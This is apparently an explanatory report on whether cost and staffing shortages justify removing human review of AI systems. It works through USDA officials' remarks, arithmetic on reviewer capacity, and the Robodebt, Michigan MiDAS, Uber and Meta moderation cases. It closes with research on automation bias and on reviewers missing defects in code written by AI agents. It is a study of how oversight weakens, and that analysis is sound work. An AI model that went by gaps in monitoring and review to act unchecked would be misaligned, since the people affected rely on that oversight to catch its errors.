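# Cost and staffing arguments for removing AI safeguards, and how to review them

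## The claim that human review of AI is unaffordable

Human review of AI means having a person check what an AI system produces or approve what it is about to do. American officials usually call this keeping a "human in the loop". Some organisations that use AI now say they no longer have the staff hours for it.

In a recent example, Rudolf Rojas, IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a Washington conference on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable in our industry or in government". The news site FedScoop reported his remarks the next day in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Rojas said that after cutbacks the department lacked the contract support for it and that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He said staff would have to let the tools do the work and report back.

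He attached the condition that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions) would get "minimal privileges, minimal role". It would run without a person only where the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between internal systems and the outside. He said USDA has these. The agency would also monitor networks and tools continuously and apply zero trust, a security approach in which no user or program gets access merely for being inside the network.

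Rojas was more tentative at a webinar on 2 November, according to MeriTalk's *USDA Official*. He was "beginning to think" that the department should consider keeping a human in the loop "for some very important things" and otherwise giving agents minimal permissions that staff could renew, reduce or withdraw. Neither account reports him naming a system that has lost its human reviewer, so his remarks seem to describe a direction rather than a finished policy.

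The cuts behind the remarks are large. USDA's workforce fell from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025, a loss of 18% in under six months, according to inspector general figures reported in *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (Clayton, 2025). But these totals cover the whole department and do not show how many hours of AI review USDA lost, or how many it had before.

The evidence for the risk management framework is weaker. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational and found that 73 had started without an authorisation to operate, the formal decision by which a senior official accepts a system's risks. The department also missed the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting minimum risk practices in place for its most consequential AI. Without an authorisation, management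 has no assurance that the controls exist, though the network may still be secure. The chief information officer's staff agreed to fix the authorisation process by 31 December 2026, about ten weeks after Rojas spoke.

Officials from other agencies at the October conference described different responses. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop, comparing deploying AI to handing a child a gun, in that the adult remains responsible. The National Institutes of Health is building deployment infrastructure that incorporates its policies, data rules and financial rules. The State Department trains new foreign service officers in how they may and may not use AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously.

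### Who asks and who decides

In this report, the operator is the organisation that deploys an AI system in its own work or product, here USDA. The provider is the company that develops the system or supplies it to the operator. A case reviewer is a person who checks individual outputs or actions, such as an official who reads an AI-drafted refusal before it goes out. Rojas also expects providers to "up their game" in how they build AI into the tools that USDA buys.

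A review body decides whether the operator may change or drop a safeguard, which is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects harm from an AI system. The body can be a committee or one official. USDA has both, according to Alvares (2025), *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*. A board for generative AI had considered more than 30 proposals and let over two dozen proceed to an exploration phase, and a chief AI officer is responsible for whether each use meets the minimum risk practices. Until the department hires an outside tester, that officer relies on evidence and testimonials from the people who lead the AI products. Those people will usually want the product to run, which may bias their reports that a safeguard isn't feasible.

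Some review bodies can also grant a waiver, a recorded permission not to meet a stated requirement. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security may now waive any requirement of the department's own AI directive, within the law and governmentwide policy. Formal waiver requests seem rare, or at least rarely public. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* covered 20 compliance plans from 2025. Most described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver.

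### What the safeguards cost and what they catch

Review before a decision takes effect is usually the most expensive safeguard, because its cost rises with every case. The reviewer compares the AI output with the file and approves, changes or rejects it while the applicant waits. This can stop an individual wrong decision before it hurts anyone, even if nobody foresaw that kind of mistake. Approving the output without opening the file costs less but loses most of the safeguard. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, made this distinction for hiring in August 2026. If an official ratifies AI output without independently reviewing the underlying record, the agency must treat the AI as a principal basis of the decision.

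Having someone check a random sample of finished cases costs far less. The sample size depends more on how rare an error the operator wants to find than on how many cases it handles. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of an error that affects 1 case in 100, but only a 26% chance if the error affects 1 case in 1,000. At six minutes a case, checking the sample takes 30 hours. Sampling can expose a recurring fault so that the operator can repair it, but it does little for a family that has already lost a payment unless the sample includes their case or the operator goes back through similar ones.

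Live monitoring tracks which data a running system reads, which actions it takes, and whether its outputs suddenly change. Most of the expense comes from building the logs and alarms and keeping people available to respond. It can catch an agent that strays outside its task or a model whose refusals double overnight. The controls Rojas described, live monitoring and limits on access, suit the security risks he is responsible for. But they are a poor substitute for a case reviewer, because an agent that stays within its permissions and wrongly refuses a farm loan would not set off a network alarm.

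Monitoring also needs staff. NIST, the US standards institute, says the barriers to monitoring deployed AI include the difficulty of scaling human-driven monitoring to keep up with rapid rollouts and of hiring and training qualified people. Rojas had a similar problem. MeriTalk reports that after an intrusion into USDA databases in late October, he struggled to find the right contacts because some of the colleagues he used to work with had left or been caught up in the reductions.

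Pre-deployment testing puts most of the cost before launch, although the operator has to repeat the tests when the system or its use changes. Testers try the system on realistic cases and look for ways to make it fail. At USDA, volunteers from various occupations try to get around an AI product's restrictions before release. Alvares credits them with finding major and minor problems that ordinary IT testing had missed. Volunteers don't need a separate budget item, but testing takes time from their other work. Testing can prevent a whole class of errors, but it will miss failures that the testers did not think to try and those that appear only when the cases change.

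Appeals let a person challenge a decision and have someone look at it again. The operator pays to review only the cases that people contest, and part of the burden falls on the person appealing, who must notice the error, gather papers and wait. An appeal can bring out facts that are not in the file, such as a change of income. However, few people will appeal a mistake in their own favour, and a low number of appeals may mean only that people do not know how to lodge one. US federal agencies must offer remedies or appeals for high-impact AI, according to a summary in the National Law Review. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety.

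### The argument in premises

The operator's case usually has this form:

1. The safeguard needs staff or money.
2. We have neither.
3. The AI system is useful.
4. Therefore the system should run without the safeguard.

The first premise is nearly always true, although the amount varies a great deal between the safeguards above. The second can mean either that the budget is too small for the safeguard or that managers have spent it on something else. The USDA Office of Inspector General attributed the department's missing authorisations to an implementation process that put the rollout of AI ahead of controls, not to a lack of staff. The third premise needs a closer look if the operator measured the system's usefulness while case reviewers were still correcting its errors. Those figures cover the system and its reviewers together, so they do not show how useful the system is alone.

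Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the operator could instead use the system on fewer cases or wait to use it. Suppose a benefits office's AI system recommends 20,000 decisions a month, but its case reviewers have time for only 12,000. The office could use the system for 12,000 decisions and handle the rest as it did before. The Library of Congress works under a similar limit. According to Will, its director of digital strategy told the October conference that the library often receives too many proposals for its AI test environment. The library gives the experiments a lot of support, which limits how much it can offer. US federal rules also require an agency to safely discontinue high-impact AI that does not comply with the minimum practices, unless the agency has a waiver or the use is a limited pilot.

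In the invented office, the skipped option would also do some harm, because 8,000 cases a month would go back to a slower process and some applicants would wait longer for money they need. To justify its conclusion, the operator must therefore also assume that running without the safeguard does less harm than running on fewer cases or waiting.

Waiting for human review may sometimes cause harm. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking and bus companies, handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent carriers escape inspection. If AI agents can request documents from carriers that nobody checks today, delaying their use leaves those carriers on the road. But the operator has to support this argument with evidence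 of harm, and a staff shortage is not such evidence. Alvares draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of shortage, warning that limited AI funding at USDA increases "the risk of improper deployments".

### Three claims that need different evidence

Operators often run together three statements: we cannot pay for the safeguard, it is not worth the price, and it does not work.

The affordability claim is that a particular operator cannot pay for human review, as in Rojas's remark in October. It concerns the operator's means, not the safeguard's value, so a richer agency with the same AI system could not make it. The relevant evidence is the operator's budget and vacancies, the hours the safeguard takes, and how the operator uses the money the AI system saves. Whether a lack of money excuses an operator from a duty is a separate legal question.

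A proportionality claim is that a safeguard costs too much for the harm it prevents, regardless of who pays. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, came close to making one in May 2026. He said that with a person in every loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor", which alone is a complaint about speed. But in the same FedScoop report he added that agencies can hand over "benign decisions" and keep people for the others, which makes it a claim about proportion. To support it, an operator needs to know how often the system errs on those decisions, how much damage an error does, what share of errors a case reviewer would catch, and what each catch costs. Whether the operator can afford the review is irrelevant to this claim. Calling a decision "benign" also doesn't show that an error would do little damage. A request for documents may look harmless,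 but a carrier could lose its licence for failing to answer one that it never received.

The effectiveness claim is that the safeguard does little or nothing to prevent the harm. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", with a person present who no longer exercises judgment. In his experiments, AI tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that reliance then made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. The research gives mixed results, and settling such a claim requires testing the case reviewers themselves, for instance on files with known mistakes. Spatola wants agencies to give officials realistic time for scrutiny, test whether they can still detect failures, and make sure they can overrule the system in practice. He does not recommend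 dropping review.

The claims are easy to confuse because one remark can contain two of them. When Rojas said in November that people should stay in the loop for "very important things", he combined his complaint about resources with a judgment about which decisions need human review. Proving the shortage would not prove that judgment right, because a department can be short of staff and still want to automate the very decisions that need checking.

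A shortage of reviewers can also produce evidence that human review is ineffective. If an operator halves its case reviewers but keeps the same caseload, the remaining reviewers have half as much time for each file and will probably miss more. The operator can then accurately report that review catches very little. A review body that receives such a report should ask what the catch rate was before the staff cut.

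## How reviewers run short, and what followed when checks were cut

Case reviewers run short when an AI system gives them more work than they have hours for. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for avoiding this as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the depth the organisation requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period.

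In the invented benefits office, each of the 20,000 monthly decisions takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, to review. The office therefore needs 2,000 hours of review a month but has 1,200. Naito calls C / (V × L) the coverage ratio, which here is 1,200 / 2,000, or 0.6.

The office is short 800 reviewer hours a month, and every way of handling the shortage has a drawback. If reviewers open every file, they have 3.6 minutes for each one. If they spend six minutes on each file they read, 8,000 decisions a month go out unread. If the office holds those decisions until a reviewer is free, the backlog grows by 8,000 a month. After six months, 48,000 people would be waiting, and clearing the backlog would take all the reviewers four months even if no new cases arrived.

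Whether reviewers should hurry through every file or leave some unread depends on how much accuracy they lose by hurrying. Reading a random 60% of the files properly catches about 60% of the errors that a full review would catch. Reading all of them in 3.6 minutes each does better only if a hurried reviewer catches more than 60% of what an unhurried one would. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more, so the office should not assume that hurried reviewers will be that accurate.

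The shortage also distorts the figures a manager would use to notice it. In Naito's notation, V is the number of outputs, p is the chance that an output contains an error, and d is the chance that a reviewer detects that error. Reviewers then miss V × p × (1 − d) errors and catch V × p × d. When overloaded reviewers detect a smaller share of errors, more get through but the office records fewer, so its monthly error count falls even though the AI system is no better.

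Naito describes the condition as an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about how much institutions can review. The arithmetic holds for any office, but the result is only as accurate as the estimate of L. If a proper review takes nine minutes rather than six, the office needs 3,000 hours and is 1,800 hours short.

### More work or fewer reviewers

The office could have reached its coverage ratio of 0.6 in two quite different ways.

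Suppose the office used to issue 12,000 decisions a month, and its 1,200 reviewer hours were exactly enough to review them. It then bought an AI system that prepares decisions faster, and the monthly total rose to 20,000. The office is now 800 hours short because AI raised V, even though neither staff nor budget was cut.

Now suppose the office has always handled 20,000 decisions, and a budget cut removes 40% of its 2,000 review hours. V stays the same and C falls. C can also fall without job cuts, for example when trainees replace experienced reviewers or when tired reviewers slow down.

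The difference matters because an office that raised V has options that an office with a budget cut may lack. It can go back to issuing fewer decisions. If it saved staff time on preparing decisions, it could also move some of those people to review. An operator that reports a shortage of reviewers after buying an AI system should be able to explain how it used the saved hours.

Most evidence that AI raises the volume of submissions comes from fields where anyone may submit work. Naito reports that researchers who adopted large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

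In such fields, hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewer hours delays the shortfall by 2.6 years. This part of the argument applies less well to a benefits office, because the number of people who might qualify limits the number of claims. AI may still help those people file more claims and longer appeals, but that would probably be a one-off rise rather than continuing growth.

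### Why checking tends to shrink

Organisations can also lose their checks gradually, without anyone deciding to remove them. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured daily work as moving around inside a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents.

Managers look for savings to keep the organisation solvent, and staff look for easier ways of working to keep their workload bearable. Both habits tend to push the work towards the point where accidents happen. A manager knows the budget and a reviewer knows when she is tired, but neither can tell how many more checks they could skip before someone gets hurt. Rasmussen thought the danger was greatest in systems with several layers of protection, because dropping one layer usually has no visible effect while the others hold.

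In the benefits office, this might start with a reviewer who has 3.6 minutes per file and notices that recommendations to approve are nearly always right. She stops opening those files and catches up with her queue. Her colleagues do the same, so the office now checks only refusals. The manager sees that the backlog is gone and concludes that the team can manage with its present hours, or with fewer. Everyone has acted sensibly given what they could see.

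The pressure to skip checks is stronger because the operator doesn't usually pay for mistakes. It sees the savings in that month's accounts. If a family wrongly loses a payment, the family bears the loss and may need months to find out what went wrong and appeal. The loss doesn't enter the operator's budget unless a court or a minister puts it there.

Competition adds to the pressure on companies. WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, carried a report that Meta was changing how it reviews product risks, partly because of a long-running push to use AI to move faster as competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap grew.

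Rasmussen's model explains why organisations keep moving in one direction, but a review body can't use it to decide whether a particular check is worth keeping. Some checks catch nothing, and from outside, an organisation that drops one of these looks just like one drifting towards an accident.

### Imposed and chosen shortages

Some reviewer shortages have causes the operator can't control. During the Great Recession, unemployment in Michigan rose above 14% and claims to the state's unemployment office surged. The office could not turn claimants away to limit its reviewers' workload. Michigan Public (2011) reported that the state's Auditor General found thousands of overpayments that the office never recovered and fraud it had failed to detect, at an estimated cost of $260 million.

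Other operators create the shortage themselves. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, Meta considered shrinking many teams by 60% on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. If a company makes such cuts and the assumption is wrong, it will have too few people, though it could have tested the assumption before letting anyone go.

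Many cases fall in between. Rojas, the USDA official who called human review untenable, did not choose the cuts to his department. But the department still decides how many AI systems to run and on which tasks, so it controls part of V even after someone else has lowered C. The answer also depends on who is speaking. A head of review may truthfully say that the finance department imposed a cut on her team, but the organisation as a whole chose that cut and can reverse it.

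The four cases below became public because they went wrong. Governments don't hold royal commissions into agencies that dropped a check and harmed no one, and some agencies have probably done harm that nobody traced. The cases can therefore show how cutting a check leads to harm, but not how often it does.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran for about four years from 2015 and demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It used fixed rules rather than anything that would now count as advanced AI. The later public inquiry called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

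The scheme's central method was income averaging. The Department of Human Services took the tax office's figure for a person's annual income and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they appear to have hidden income and to owe money.

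The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch led only to a manual review. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file for relevant information. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that Robodebt was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by the end of 2016.

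That is roughly 50 times the earlier volume, so the department would have needed about 50 times as many officer hours to give each case the same attention as before. Instead, it removed the officer's check from the ordinary process and left it largely to the people who received the notices to show that the figures were wrong. Those who no longer received benefits and did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds.

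The government made the change to save money. The scheme was part of a package of measures meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In the preface to the inquiry's report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Commissioner Catherine Holmes described a rushed introduction and public servants eager to oblige "ministers on a quest for savings". The department was short of reviewers because the government itself had planned more cases than any realistic number of reviewers could have handled.

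*Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records the finding that the Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese said there were more than 500,000 victims.

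The later bill has several parts:

- A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement worth about A$1.2 billion. Much of that was money the government returned or debts it cancelled.
- Compensation for individuals was small. Money magazine reports that 54% of the recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.
- The inquiry estimated the government's costs of implementing and running the scheme, and of related work, at A$971.391 million, a figure that Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, read out from its report.
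- In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation to settle a second round of the litigation.

Some of the published totals may overlap, so they can't be reliably added up. But the A$971 million alone is nearly two-thirds of what the government had hoped to save from the whole package.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) devotes part of its text to the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings. One of its 57 recommendations is that agencies write down the assumptions and data behind such estimates. Another is that they give this material to the finance department, so that someone outside the agency can test it.

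It is less clear how much of the harm came from removing the officers and how much from the averaging rule. Officers would have found many of the errors if they had asked for payslips, but would have approved them if instructed to accept averaged income. A similar scheme in Michigan offers some evidence on this.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decides whether people qualify for unemployment benefits and whether they have committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made many of the fraud decisions without staff involvement. The state had bought it to replace an old mainframe and make the unemployment agency more efficient. The agency also had reason to look for more fraud, because the Auditor General had criticised it in 2011 for missing so much during the recession. It could have pursued both aims while keeping staff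 involved in every fraud decision.

FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people accused of fraud faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Michigan Public (2016) and Associated Press (2017) reported that the state later re-examined the cases the computer had decided and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

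The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases that the computer had identified but that staff had some part in. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. The agency upheld 7,582 fraud findings and overturned 6,872 (47.5%).

So about half of the findings survived where staff had been involved, against about one in 14 where the computer had acted alone. This is the closest any of the four cases comes to comparing decisions made with and without a person. The comparison is rough because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and staff may have handled those with clearer evidence. The figures also don't show what the staff did, and while some may have investigated the case, others may have done little more than pass it along.

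Even so, 47.5% is a very high reversal rate for a process that included people. In 72% of those reversals, or about 4,900 cases, the agency had averaged the person's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. If staff checked only whether the computer had applied that rule correctly, they would have approved the error every time. Putting people back into such a process does not help much unless they have the time and authority to question the rule.

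The appeals process, which should have caught some of these errors, also failed. The Auditor General found that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify people of the accusations against them, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Open Minds also gives MiDAS an error rate of 92%, but that figure covers only appealed cases, 8% of which confirmed the fraud finding. Because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, the figure is a poorer guide to the system's overall error rate than the state's own re-examination.

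Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. In 2016 it then had to review more than 20,000 cases the computer had decided, as well as the 28,000 with some staff involvement. This was much harder than the review it had skipped, because the files were several years old and people had already paid. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

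### Uber's second test driver

Uber cut a two-person check to one person. Its Advanced Technologies Group had been testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with two employees in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded anything unusual the car did.

In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, records two reasons. With one person per car, the company could run more test cars. Uber also thought a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for the driver to do alone. In the capacity condition, Uber halved L, the staff time for each hour of testing, so that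 it could raise V. It was short of staff only relative to the number of cars it wanted on the road.

About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and investigators concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

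By then Uber had weakened several other protections. It had switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo builds into the car, to prevent radar interference. Uber's own system did not brake in an emergency if braking could only soften a collision, not prevent it. Cameras recorded the test drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed footage of the driver involved in the crash. Each of these protections might have seemed dispensable while the others remained, which is the situation Rasmussen worried about.

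The NTSB named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It did not list the removal of the second person as a cause or contributing factor, but it concluded in its findings that the change gave the remaining driver more to do, took away a layer of protection and made the effects of the weak supervision worse. It did not conclude that a second person would have prevented the death.

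The details suggest that losing the second person mattered more here than the extra work. The NTSB objected that the tablet required drivers to look away from the road, but its records show that this driver was not using it just before the crash. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen the pedestrian. The NTSB also thought a second person would remind the driver of her responsibilities, and she seems unlikely to have streamed a show for a whole trip beside a co-worker. This is a guess about one trip, and two people can become inattentive together.

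Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB should not have treated the driver as the probable cause and Uber as merely contributing, because the loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 uneventful trips round the same route. The argument has force, since the NTSB itself wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. An operator that knows this and still relies on one person to do it has little excuse when that person fails. But Green's point also counts against the idea that adding people is enough, because a second person on the same route would have grown bored too.

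Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. The company closed its Tempe operation in May and did not test on public roads again until 20 December 2018. Each car then carried two people and a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. As of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, down from 45. According to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Uber's decision to bring back the second person suggests that it could have afforded one all along, at least for a smaller fleet.

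### Meta's moderators

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI for most moderation of Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. The contractors included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta had depended on tens of thousands of contract workers in countries including India, Spain and the Philippines. The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026) describes a change over several years, in which people would still handle complex cases and train and evaluate the systems.

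Meta moved content review to AI quickly. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did 50% of the company's content review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the Financial Times, says Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It dates the first half of the change to 2025, earlier than the other reports suggest. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year.

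Meta disputes that cost was the motive and says the AI systems do the job better. In Meta's own tests, the systems made on average 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more actual violations. If Meta is right, it removed a check because it had something better, and the case doesn't belong with the other three.

Some of its employees disagree. They told the Guardian in November 2026 that the change had been "a mess", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. Users now find it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Some teams have only two-thirds or half of their former staff, and one employee tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

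Both accounts could be true, because the average error rate can fall while the rate for some users rises. Suppose human moderators make 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions in any language. The AI system makes 8 in English, which accounts for 90% of decisions, and 15 in other languages. Its average is then 8.7, or 13% fewer mistakes than the humans make, while people who post in other languages face 50% more. These numbers are invented, but a review body would need the real error rates for each language before it could rely on Meta's figure. It would also need the number of decisions. If the AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes barely changes.

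Halving a team also need not create a shortage if AI takes over half of its work, but AI tends to take the easy half. A team with 1,000 cases a week, half taking two minutes each and half taking ten, has 100 hours of work. If AI handles all the short cases, the rest still need about 83 hours. A manager who halves the team because it has half as many cases leaves it with 50 hours of staff time. Meta's plan to keep people for complex cases would have this effect unless the company based staffing on hours rather than case counts.

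Comparing the models with human moderators also requires someone to decide which was right, and disputed cases usually need a skilled person with time to look. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. As slang, satire and politics change, the company will need new human judgments both to train the models and to check whether the 13% still holds.

It is too early to know how much the change will harm Meta or its users. The staff accounts are anonymous and come from people whose jobs are at risk, and Meta, which supplied the figures on its side, may save billions. Meta points to users' ability to appeal as a protection. It could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many appeals succeed in each language, and how long they take, before and after the moderators left.

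## Whether human review prevents enough harm to be worth its cost

An operator short of staff may have a better argument for dropping human review, which is that its case reviewers add very little. If they miss most of the AI system's errors and overturn some of its correct decisions, the operator is paying for a safeguard that barely protects anyone. Experiments support this argument more than many AI rules allow for.

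### People and AI deciding together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did together. The paper compared the combination with whichever of the two was better alone.

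On average, the combination did worse (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 is like dropping from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. The combination did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but the people often reduced the AI systems' performance.

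For a review body, the average matters less than whether people or the AI system did better alone. Adding a person made results worse than the system's own when the system was better (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the AI system was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the system, which was still below the system's own accuracy. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the system.

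An operator that cites the meta-analysis therefore has to show that its AI system beats its own staff on its own cases. It can fairly add that reviewing cases is a decision task, and on decision tasks people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but that result comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The experiments are also more than three years old, and as AI systems improve, more of them will outperform the people who check them.

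There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to a benefits office. The experiments differed so much that their average is a poor prediction for any one workplace. They also mostly measured accuracy or quality, while a review body cares about harm. Suppose reviewers correct 50 refusals that would each have left a family unable to pay its rent, but wrongly change 60 other payments by a few pounds. They have lowered accuracy but prevented much more harm than they caused.

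*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and suggests that their experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, when there was feedback (g = 0.12) and worse when there was none (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

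Real case reviewers may also get little feedback. An official who approves a wrong refusal might learn of the mistake months later if the applicant appeals, but more likely never will. Berger and colleagues point out that late or unreliable feedback also makes learning harder. Telling reviewers each week which of their decisions were wrong would be an inexpensive step to try before concluding that they can't do the job.

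### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, quotes a standard definition that includes omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. A benefits reviewer makes an omission error if she doesn't notice that a payslip is missing because the AI system overlooked it. She makes a commission error if she approves the system's recommendation to refuse a claim even though the file shows that the applicant qualifies.

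Experience does not seem to prevent automation bias. Radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms less accurately when the AI software's suggestion was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers an experiment in which predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points, so whether relying on the model helped or hurt clinicians depended on whether the model was biased.

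In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI system's work. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, a catch rate of 39%. The catch rate is the share of errors put before reviewers that they find and correct. It corresponds to d in Naito's notation if reviewers correct every error they detect.

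Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

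A benefits reviewer can fail in the same way. She may confirm that the name, dates and arithmetic are right but still approve a decision based on the wrong year's income. If the operator marks that file "reviewed", the label is evidence only that she opened it.

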